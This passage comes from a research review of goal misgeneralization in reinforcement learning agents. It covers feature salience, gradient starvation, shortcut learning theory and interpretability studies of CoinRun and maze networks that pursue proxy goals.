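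The learning curves suggest why. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. An agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross without responding to its shape, so it has little incentive to learn the shape. The order of training therefore mattered when two goals shared a feature. Crosses often scored much lower when they came second than when they came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

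This means that a salience ranking measured in freshly initialized networks may not hold for a network that has already been trained. Such a network can keep using a less salient feature that already earns the reward, even when another feature is easier to learn from random weights. The experiment is also a small-scale example of how earlier training can determine what a network learns from a later reward. It supports the general argument only indirectly, because that argument is about pretraining on human data, and the earlier training here was also reinforcement learning in the same mazes.

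Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one architecture, one algorithm, one kind of task and a single seed for each training history. They argue that the many combinations of features serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is only partly convincing, because each shape's score comes from three of the 12 single-goal agents and each colour's from four. The 96 two-stage agents are copies of the same 12 with more training, so a chance effect in the first stage could carry over to eight of them. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference, the contrast between the red-cross and red-diamond agents may be partly due to chance.

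The broader findings are better supported. The results on persistence and blocking are averages over many matched histories, and the cross also ranks high in a model that Brown and Young fitted to all 298 agents to predict preferences from training history.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Langosco's agent seemed to follow colour, but Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. Both teams trained convolutional networks from random weights with PPO in mazes, so neither the algorithm nor the broad type of network can explain the difference. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the biases of convolutional networks, citing earlier work on image classifiers that found the same thing.

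In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test that psychologists use with young children. They showed a network an object together with two others, one matching its shape and one matching its colour, and recorded which it treated as more similar. Fifteen networks that differed only in their seed chose the shape match in 62.8% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, although their classification accuracy was nearly identical. All of them developed a bias towards shape, so in this experiment the seed changed the strength of the bias but not its direction. But these networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Ritter and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the labels. People often name objects by their shape, so learning those names favours shape in a way that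 learning to navigate a maze does not.

Other classifiers favour colour. In one experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each perfectly predicted the label. They then broke these links to see which cue the networks had used. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, from ten different starting points each. All three architectures relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with little variation between runs. This agrees with the order Hermann and Lampinen found.

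Scimeca and colleagues suggest that such preferences depend only on the nature of the cues, not on the architecture. If so, salience would be a property of the feature, and one ranking of features might hold for any network. Their evidence shows that very different networks can prefer the same cues in the same images, but not that the ranking carries over to different images, and several results suggest that it doesn't. One of Ritter's networks chose the shape match 68% of the time on one set of photographs and 97% of the time on another. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that a bias towards shape over texture grew in every model tested as the background texture became less prominent.

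Which feature an agent chooses depends on its earlier training as well as on the images it sees. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent learned the meanings of words in a simulated world. After training on eight shape words and eight colour words, it tended to assume that a new word referred to colour. It developed a clear bias towards shape only when the researchers taught it 20 shape words and no colour words.

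So salience seems to depend on the combination of the learner, including its history, and the kind of input it receives. This could explain why the maze experiments conflict even if both results are right. Every object in Brown and Young's mazes filled a 16-by-16-pixel square, whereas an object in the large mazes that Langosco's team used could shrink to between one and four coloured pixels, which leaves hardly any shape to detect. Resolution is less likely to explain the colour effects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, because each object in their 5-by-5 mazes had about 13 pixels in each direction.

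The background may matter more there. In all these experiments the agent usually trained with one object in view, so it only had to tell the object from the maze. The best features for doing this depend on the maze. A red object on a black background is absent from the green channel. Red and blue objects on a light floor both appear in that channel as dark marks, so a network that uses it can tell them apart only by shape. Neither team tried the other's objects in its own maze, so this explanation remains a guess.

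If salience depends on the pairing, it has to be measured on the specific network and images being studied, and neither of the larger maze studies did this before training. Brown and Young's ranking is based on what their trained agents pursued, so it can be used to predict how other agents will behave but not to explain why those agents behaved as they did.

A single ranking may not describe the choices of even one trained agent. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input specified some of the goals and left others open. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers describe the choice between them as "often inexplicable". As a tentative explanation, they suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended signals for which goal to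 pursue. A choice that looks random could then follow reliably from some detail of the level, much as the layout of the maze helped to predict whether Mini's networks went to the cheese. Brown and Young's scores could not reveal such an effect, because they combine 100 different mazes for each pair of objects and record only how often the agent chose each object.

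## Why gradient learning favours the more salient of two redundant features

In the experiments on colour and shape, researchers inferred salience from what the trained agents pursued. Psychologists who study animal learning define it precisely, without relying on that inference, as a number that sets how fast an animal learns about a cue. When two cues always appear together, their saliences also determine how much the animal relies on each. Almost the same arithmetic applies to gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

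### Salience in animal learning

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how an animal comes to associate a cue, such as a light, with an outcome, such as a shock. The rule, as it appears in *How common is a common error term*, is

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of one cue's association with the outcome, and ΔV is its change on a single trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. α is the cue's learning rate, which is its salience, and β is the outcome's learning rate. All the cues share one prediction error, λ − ΣV, so they all stop gaining strength once they jointly predict the outcome.

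Suppose two cues start at zero and always appear together. On every trial they gain strength in proportion to their saliences, so they finish in that proportion too:

V₁ = λα₁/(α₁ + α₂) and V₂ = λα₂/(α₁ + α₂)

A cue that is nine times as salient as its partner ends up with 90% of the associative strength, although both predict the outcome equally well. Psychologists call this overshadowing. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates it with a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and a seasonal smell. The squirrel learns to follow the smell, and when the season ends it fails to recognize the tree. Explaining overshadowing by salience need not be circular, because salience can be measured separately. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* describes a cue's salience, α, as a learning speed. An experimenter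 can therefore estimate α by training animals on each cue alone, then predict what they will do after training on both.

Ivan Pavlov had reported a more extreme result, in which the weaker of two cues produced no response by itself. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, suspected this was because some of Pavlov's dogs already had experience with the stronger cue. When he trained rats from the start on a light together with an 80-decibel noise, they learned something about both. This fits the rule, which gives the less salient cue a smaller but nonzero share.

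Earlier training had a much larger effect. Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food, and he paired a three-minute light, noise or both with a brief shock. Rats press less when they expect a shock, so he compared the presses during the cue (B) with those in the three minutes before it (A). The ratio B/(A + B) is 0.50 if the cue has no effect and 0 if the rat stops pressing. After eight shocks paired with the light and noise together, the light alone gave a median ratio of 0.05. In rats that had 16 trials with the noise alone before the same eight joint trials, the light gave 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 of rats that had only received shocks with the noise.

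Kamin called this blocking. Under the rule, the noise already predicts the shock, so the error is close to zero and the light's association with the shock barely grows. Yet the rats had noticed the light, because their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when it first accompanied the noise. A learner can therefore detect a feature without coming to rely on it, and its success in training will not show whether it relies on that feature.

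### A linear example

The simplest artificial learner with the same behaviour multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the features always occur together, with strengths 3 and 1, and the correct output is always 1. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the output is ŷ = 3w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by

Δw = η(1 − ŷ) × (3, 1)

where η is the step size. Every step goes in the direction (3, 1), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1. They stop changing when the output reaches 1, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The strong feature alone then produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the weak one alone produces 0.1.

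This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with saliences of 9 and 1. The weight on a stronger feature changes faster, and the feature also has more effect on the output for a given weight, so a threefold difference in strength becomes a ninefold difference in reliance.

Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, including (0, 1), which uses only the weak feature. Gradient descent finds (0.3, 0.1) because that is the closest solution to where it started. If earlier training had left the weights at (0, 1), the error would already be zero and the model would never learn to use the strong feature. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, suggests that agents adopt the simplest goal that works because more settings of a network's weights produce it. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. In the linear example, the starting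 point and the speed of learning determine the solution.

Now suppose that the weak feature is the intended one and the strong feature is a proxy. In 2% of examples the strong feature appears alone, and the correct output is 0. Only (0, 1) now fits all the data, but gradient descent takes a long time to get there. Its speed depends on the average products of the features, which form the matrix

H = [9, 2.94; 2.94, 0.98]

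with a semicolon between the rows. The matrix has two special directions, its eigenvectors, along which the error shrinks independently. The rate in each direction is proportional to an eigenvalue. The fast direction is close to (3, 1) and raises both weights together. The slow one is close to (−1, 3) and shifts reliance from the strong feature to the weak one.

| Share of examples with the strong feature alone | Eigenvalue for the initial fit | Eigenvalue for the correction | Ratio |
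|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.96 | 0.0177 | about 560 |
| 20% | 9.65 | 0.149 | about 65 |

With a step size of 0.1 and a 2% share, a single step reduces the average squared error from 0.98 to 0.016. The strong feature alone still produces an output of 0.88, and reducing this to 0.1 takes about 1,200 more steps. With a 20% share, it takes about 135. Someone watching only the error would think training was almost finished after the first step.

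Rarity accounts for most of the delay in correction, while salience determines how far wrong the learner is when that delay begins. If the two features were equally strong, with the same combined strength, the ratio at 2% would still be about 200. If the intended feature had strength 3 and the proxy strength 1, the ratio would be about 545, but the proxy alone would produce only 0.1 after the initial fit.

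The example is an illustration, not a model of CoinRun, where displacing the coin in 2% of levels was enough. The example has only two weights, fixed features and a correct answer for every input, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn its own features from an occasional reward.

### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on a different measure of error, cross-entropy, under which an example contributes less gradient as the network's output moves further toward the correct label. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the output ŷ be the predicted label. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yŷ)), and its gradient with respect to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(yŷ)). This factor is 0.5 when the output is zero, but only 0.007 once a salient feature has brought yŷ to 5. The network then gets very little gradient from that example for learning a less salient feature, even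 if that feature predicts the label just as well.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Lajoie and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They treat the network's output as linear in its weights, which is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, and divide what it can learn into independent directions. Direction j has strength sⱼ, and zⱼ* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Direction i starves direction j if

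dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to another when the two have unequal strengths and their learning is slightly coupled. The linear example behaves similarly. If the strong feature has strength s, the weak one alone produces an output of 1/(s² + 1), so raising s from 3 to 10 reduces this output from 0.1 to about 0.01. But the "features" in the proof are mathematical directions, which may not correspond to anything like colour or shape. When the two features of the linear example always occur together, they form just one such direction.

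The team also tested the effect in networks that do not meet the proof's assumptions. In one experiment, a network had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 apart from 5 to 9, and the colour of each digit usually matched its label. When they reversed the link between colour and label, accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The drop is limited evidence about salience, because even an ideal classifier would have followed colour when colour and shape disagreed. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, while shape could match at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

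Their experiment with celebrity photographs avoids this problem. The task was to classify hair as blond or dark, so gender could not be a better guide to the label than hair colour. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. As in the linear example, a small share of examples that contradicted the proxy did little to reduce the network's reliance on it.

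If starvation is part of the cause, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help, because well-fitted examples would then keep their influence. Pezeshki's team penalized large outputs to do this, and accuracy on the worst group of photographs rose to 83.2%. In the digit experiment, the same penalty raised accuracy with reversed colours to 68.4%. The network still responded to colour alone, but it had also learned the shapes. These gains probably overstate what a designer could achieve without knowing the proxy, since the researchers used the test environment to tune the penalty for the digits and tuned four settings for the photographs.

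### Availability against predictivity

In this theory, a feature's strength combines its availability, or how easily it can be extracted, with its predictivity. Hermann and colleagues pointed this out and designed their experiments to separate the two.

Each synthetic example begins with two hidden numbers, the "core" feature and a less predictive "shortcut". Each number is drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and the farther apart the centres are, the better the feature predicts the label. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it across 100 inputs in a random direction, and added the two results. Amplification changes a feature's scale without adding any information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore the scale.

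Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples, then had it classify 900 test points covering a grid of combinations of the two features. They measured how much more closely the network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for an ideal classifier. The resulting bias, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.53 for one of the networks they show. Averaged over ten runs, the bias increased with the shortcut's amplification and with the number of layers in the network.

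A similar effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square. The colour of each shape carried one feature, and the shape's size set how available that feature was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when the circle had four times the square's area, even if the circle was less predictive. This supports the salience reading because the experimenters chose the sizes before training and varied them independently of predictivity.

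Linear networks showed little bias, which is compatible with the linear example because the data differ. Hermann's two features each have their own noise, so they disagree often enough to leave one best linear solution, and rescaling a feature does not change that solution. In the linear example, the features never disagree at first, so many solutions fit equally well and the features' relative strengths determine which one training reaches. Once the features disagree in 2% of examples, their relative strengths affect how long the correction takes but not the final solution.

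A linear model can explain why a learner favours the more salient of two equally predictive features, or why a learner that stops training early has the wrong goal. It does not explain how salience could permanently outweigh a difference in predictivity, which the argument about erroneous supervision depends on. Hermann's results with nonlinear networks do show this, though the difference in predictivity was only a few percentage points.

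Their theory for a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network should favour the weaker predictor once its amplification is about 1.24 times as great. However, the theorem gives only the direction of the bias, and only the experiments show that the bias can be large. The two features have identical effects on the measure of sensitivity through its first eight derivatives and differ only at the ninth, and the derivation assumes little noise and a simplified network.

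### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Both of these theories rely on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which describes how learning about one input affects a network's output on another. For inputs x and x′, it is the dot product

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x would change with a small change in each weight. If K is large, a training step on x also moves the output at x′. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training. The error on the training data then splits into independent patterns, the kernel's eigenvectors, and with squared error each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where λ is now its eigenvalue and t is time. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to inputs outside the training data. For the linear model, the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues are the ones in the table, apart from a factor for the number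 of examples.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies this to data that form clusters, such as photographs of waterbirds that mostly have water behind them. It proves that in a linear network, patterns that belong to larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. It also derives how much the trained network relies on each cluster. If the clusters' centres are at right angles and have length 1, a cluster that makes up a share π of the data gets a weight of

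π/(σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Noise can therefore make the advantage of the common pattern permanent, whereas in the noiseless linear example the learner eventually corrects its mistake.

Here the advantage comes mainly from how often a pattern occurs, which is closer to density than to salience. But a cluster's eigenvalue also increases with the length of its centre, which plays the same role as strength in the linear example. Researchers would have to vary frequency and length separately to learn which produced a shortcut.

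The paper also shows that a strong penalty on outputs makes the cross-entropy solution approach the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. Gradient starvation under cross-entropy is therefore not the only cause of shortcuts.

The paper's results on photographs are weaker evidence that salience came first. A kernel-based measure gave higher availability to the labels that networks wrongly learned than to the true labels. However, the researchers identified the wrong labels from trained networks' predictions, and the network was already pretrained. Their experiment with handwritten digits is more convincing. They added a small patch to some images and found that enlarging it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels raised its measured availability, as it should if the measure captures how prominent the patch is.

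Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, object that the kernel theory treats a network's features as fixed, but real networks change them during training. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network relied first on colour and later on the digit itself. Smaller training batches reduced the bias toward colour, and noise in the images increased it. They conclude from their theory that training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours the correct feature. They assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features. They also define the correct feature as one that always matches the label, and the shortcut as one that sometimes doesn't. If the two never disagree in training, as in CoinRun with fixed coins, neither fits the data better, so it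 is unclear why longer training should make the network switch.

### Brown and Young's latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model applies similar mathematics to the goals of reinforcement learning agents. It represents an agent's preferences with a list w of ten numbers instead of simulating the agent's 4.8 million weights. It then calculates how these numbers would change if training directly increased the agent's chance of reward. They call the method latent policy gradients and compare it to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

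An object is a list φ of ten features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross. The agent assigns it the value

v = φ · Sw

S is the saliency matrix, which sets how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one affects another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is Π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training increases

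J = Π + τh(Π)

where h(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when success and failure are equally likely. The constant τ therefore stops the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable.

The direction of learning follows from three derivatives:

dJ/dΠ = 1 + τ log((1 − Π)/Π) = 1 − τv

dΠ/dv = Π(1 − Π)

dv/dw = Sᵀφ

Their product is the gradient:

∇J = (1 − τv) Π(1 − Π) Sᵀφ

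The first two factors are just numbers, so w always moves along Sᵀφ. It stops when v reaches 1/τ. From a starting point w₀, it ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is the projection of w₀ onto the set of points where the goal has value 1/τ, or in other words the smallest change to w that gives the goal this value. Gradient descent in the linear example also moved to the nearest solution. For an agent that starts with w₀ = 0, the value of any other object φ′ is

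v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ)/‖Sᵀφ‖²

SSᵀ therefore measures how similar two objects are to this kind of learner. Its diagonal gives each feature's salience, and its off-diagonal entries show how training on one feature changes the value of another.

With two features and the diagonal matrix S = diag(3, 1), a goal with both features gives Sᵀφ = (3, 1) and ‖Sᵀφ‖² = 10. The first feature alone is then worth 0.9/τ and the second 0.1/τ, the same 90/10 split as before. At τ = 0.698, Brown and Young's best fit, an agent offered one object with each feature would choose the object with the stronger feature about three times as often as the other, although it values that object nine times as much.

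In the matrix they fitted to all their agents, the diagonal entries of SSᵀ are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. When these numbers and the smaller off-diagonal ones are put into the formula, an agent trained on a red cross gets 67% of the goal's value from the cross and 33% from red. For a red diamond, 56% comes from red and 44% from the diamond. The same matrix can thus explain why their red-cross agent preferred the shape and their red-diamond agent the colour, although the real red-diamond agent's preference was stronger than the 56% to 44% split suggests.

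The formula also produces blocking. Suppose the red-diamond agent goes on to train on a red cross. It already values red, so the red cross starts with 42% of its final value and there is less left to learn. By the end, the cross accounts for 25% of the value instead of 67%, and red has risen to 75%. Brown and Young's real agent changed in the same two ways.

### Predicting agents outside the fitted set

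Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to the choices of 298 agents. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, with zero meaning a perfect prediction. Predicting that every outcome was equally likely scored 0.368. The fitted model scored 0.151, and 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting, so its accuracy was not just the result of overfitting. A version with a separate value for each feature in each agent, 2,980 parameters in total, scored 0.125.

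They also fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. It scored 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities and 0.264 for a version that considered only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.202, so most of the success came from information about which goals an agent had trained on rather than their order. When fitted to agents trained without distractors, the model predicted those trained with them about as well as it predicted other held-out agents.

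This partly answers the worry that a salience explanation is circular. The model could have failed when a matrix fitted to some agents was used to predict others. Because it passed this test, the salience account does more than describe each result after the fact.

But the agents in the test were not fully independent of those in the fit. Many two-stage agents were copies of one-stage agents, so an accidental preference in an original could help the model predict its copies. The test also covered only one architecture and one kind of maze. A single matrix also cannot represent differences between random seeds.

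S also comes entirely from behaviour, but researchers could use the neural tangent kernel to measure salience before training. SSᵀ describes how training on one object changes the agent's response to another, and the kernel measures much the same thing in an untrained network. Researchers could compute the kernel for pictures of the twelve objects in an untrained agent and predict which feature the agent will follow before training it. Repeating this with different seeds would show whether the initial network also accounts for the exceptions. If the predictions failed, that would suggest that salience develops during training.

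### When behaviour changes the data

The classification theories above all assume a fixed set of examples. In the linear example, the share of examples that contradict the proxy stays at 2% whatever the learner does. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so its current goal affects how much evidence it gets against that goal.

An agent's behaviour changes the data it trains on, which can help or hinder correction of the proxy. In CoinRun, long failed attempts add to the evidence against the proxy. But an agent whose proxy leads it away from the places where the two goals differ would encounter those places less often as it improved. The eigenvalues of the matrix H for a fixed dataset describe neither process, because H would change during training.

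Brown and Young's model captures a little of this. The factor Π(1 − Π) in its gradient is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, but less than 0.01 when the goal's value is −5, so an agent that hardly ever reaches an object learns about it very slowly. However, the model uses exact probabilities, whereas a real agent must reach the goal by chance before it can learn from the reward. The feature that happened to guide its first few successes could then determine what it tries next. The model leaves out this element of chance, and their mazes would have been a weak test of that omission, because the goal is fairly easy to find at random in an open 8-by-8 maze.

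The learning signal also differs. In PPO, the critic's estimate plays much the same role as the combined prediction in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Once the agent nearly always succeeds and the critic predicts this success, little signal remains for learning a second feature. This would resemble gradient starvation, but the proof by Pezeshki's team covers cross-entropy on fixed labels, not a critic that is still learning or a policy that changes its own data.

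The analogy with animal learning may fail for at least one effect, *overexpectation*. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes how an animal learns that each of two cues predicts a reward and then receives a single reward after both together. Its response to each cue weakens because the two had jointly predicted too much. An agent that prefers an object more strongly than necessary still gets the full reward, so reward alone does not weaken the preference. In Brown and Young's model, only the entropy term weakens it. Training agents on two goals separately, and then on one that combines their features, would test whether the term describes a real effect.

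The model also does not cover the kind of proxy found in CoinRun and the corner maze. Its ten features are colours and shapes that each contribute separately to an object's value, so it cannot predict how a network weighs an object against a location or a habitual action.

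## What has been found inside networks trained from scratch

An agent that runs past a coin may have a network that doesn't represent coins at all, or one that represents them but doesn't use them to decide where to go. The second case resembles Kamin's rats, which noticed the light but did not come to rely on it. If the agent's network already represents coins, a little later feedback might be enough to connect that representation to its actions. Otherwise, the agent first has to learn to recognize a coin, possibly from a supervisor who makes mistakes.

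### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of their CoinRun agent, the part that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco's team also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's output responds to small changes in each pixel. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence, because the maps sometimes highlighted the coin too, and they acknowledge that the coin may have had some effect on the critic's estimate.

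The actor had learned a different proxy from the critic. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stayed there or come back.

The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so both had access to the same visual features. A single ranking of features by salience therefore cannot explain why the two learned different proxies. They probably did so because they compute different things. Going right is nearly always a good move in CoinRun, so the actor can do well without detecting where the level ends. The critic has to estimate how soon the reward will come, which requires some sign that the end is near. The coin and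 the wall both provided this sign in every training level, and the critic learned to rely on the wall.

The critic is a better test of salience than the actor because it needed at least one of two visible features, the wall or the coin. Its reliance on the wall, which is much larger than the coin, fits the experiments in which networks relied too heavily on the larger of two shapes. But Langosco's team did not vary the size of either object, so they cannot say whether size was the reason.

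The critic's insensitivity to the coin also doesn't prove that the shared layers fail to represent it. Trinh and Nguyen's findings suggest that these layers don't represent the coin, at least in the agents they studied. Fitting a linear probe for the coin to those layers would test this more directly.

### Coin detectors in another CoinRun network

A different CoinRun network did develop a coin detector. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the original version of the game, in which the coin is always at the end. They calculated how much each channel in the third of the network's five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's estimate, and grouped the channels into a few features. They looked at which parts of the game's images activated each feature most. One feature responded to coins, and others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving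 left.

A network can learn to detect coins even if they only ever appear at the end of the level. The critic also seems to have used this information. In one case, the network apparently misclassified a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall as a coin, and the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

However, attribution cannot show how much the critic relied on the coin compared with the wall. Hilton and colleagues describe an estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. The linear example in the previous section had the same ambiguity. Only moving the coin would reveal the difference. Hilton's team did not test this, so their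 agent might also have run past a moved coin.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one critic responded to coins and the other did not. Hilton's team trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco's, and used a simpler network and a slightly different version of the game. Whether an agent represents a coin that never moves may therefore depend on these details as well as on how salient the coin is.

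To check that the network used the features they had identified, Hilton and colleagues removed two of them. If a feature corresponds to the direction v in the layer's activations, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

makes that layer ignore anything along v. They tested each edited network on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and had almost no effect on other failures. This is good evidence that the network used the feature. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit thus caused only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness would have caused, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The second feature they removed was for enemies moving left. They did not remove the coin feature, so its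 influence on the agent's actions is unknown.

### Varied levels and recognizable features

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could recognize these features only because CoinRun's levels were so varied. Under their "diversity hypothesis," people can usually interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the features they could interpret detected objects.

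They tested this by training networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight main features made sense. The table shows their ratings and the networks' results on unseen levels, both averaged over two training runs.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
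| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level would take, and it used irrelevant background objects to track its progress. The interpretability ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. Hilton's team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

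If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain which features a network contains, but not which ones guide the agent. CoinRun's levels varied in layout while the coin stayed at the end, and the network still formed separate features for coins and walls. Varied training can therefore teach a network the intended concept without teaching the agent to follow that concept rather than a proxy.

The coin feature may also be cruder than its name suggests. Hilton and colleagues think the network recognizes objects by small configurations of pixels, which is enough in a game with only a few kinds of picture. This would explain why the network could treat a brown shape as a coin. If a supervisor later trained the agent to use this feature, the agent might seek coins in ordinary levels and something else in unfamiliar ones.

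### A maze network that locates the cheese

The clearest evidence that an agent can detect an object and still go elsewhere comes from the maze agent trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 corner region. About halfway through its network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to positions in the image. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. In their examples, these channels mark the cheese even when it is far from the corner and the agent is more likely to ignore it.

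They tested whether these channels affected behaviour by replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze. In 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The replacement changed this action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carried some other information.

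A second measurement gave a less clear result. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The difference between the first two figures is in the expected direction, but Mini's team acknowledge that it is smaller than it should be if the channels encoded only the cheese's location. Averaging over all squares may also hide large effects at the few where the agent has to choose.

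Editing the channels directly gave more striking results. The layer has 32,768 activations, and setting a single one to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities of the t correct moves on the direct route to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These values are less impressive than they look, because P is a probability per move. If P is 0.695 on a ten-move route, the agent has only a 2.6% chance of making all ten moves without a mistake. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have had further ways of locating cheese.

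The edits made the agent more likely to reach a target at every distance from the route to the corner, but it was still less likely to reach targets far from that route than targets near it. Similarly, in the behavioural analysis, the distance between the real cheese and the corner was the most useful of the three distances for prediction, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The network seems to locate the cheese wherever it is, and the cheese's position then seems to affect how strongly the agent pursues it.

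Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the difference did not make it pursue cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, while subtracting that vector had no effect. Researchers can therefore manipulate some representation of each goal, but neither vector can both strengthen and weaken the agent's pursuit of that goal.

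This network provides limited evidence about the CoinRun agent because its cheese could be anywhere in a 25-square region during training. It had to find the cheese to earn its reward, so it is not surprising that it learned to. The network whose cheese was always in the same corner square is a closer parallel to the CoinRun agent, whose coin never moved during training. Mini's team tested that network's behaviour but did not look for cheese channels in it. Finding them there would show that a network can represent the intended goal even when training does not require it to.

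### Human chess concepts without human games

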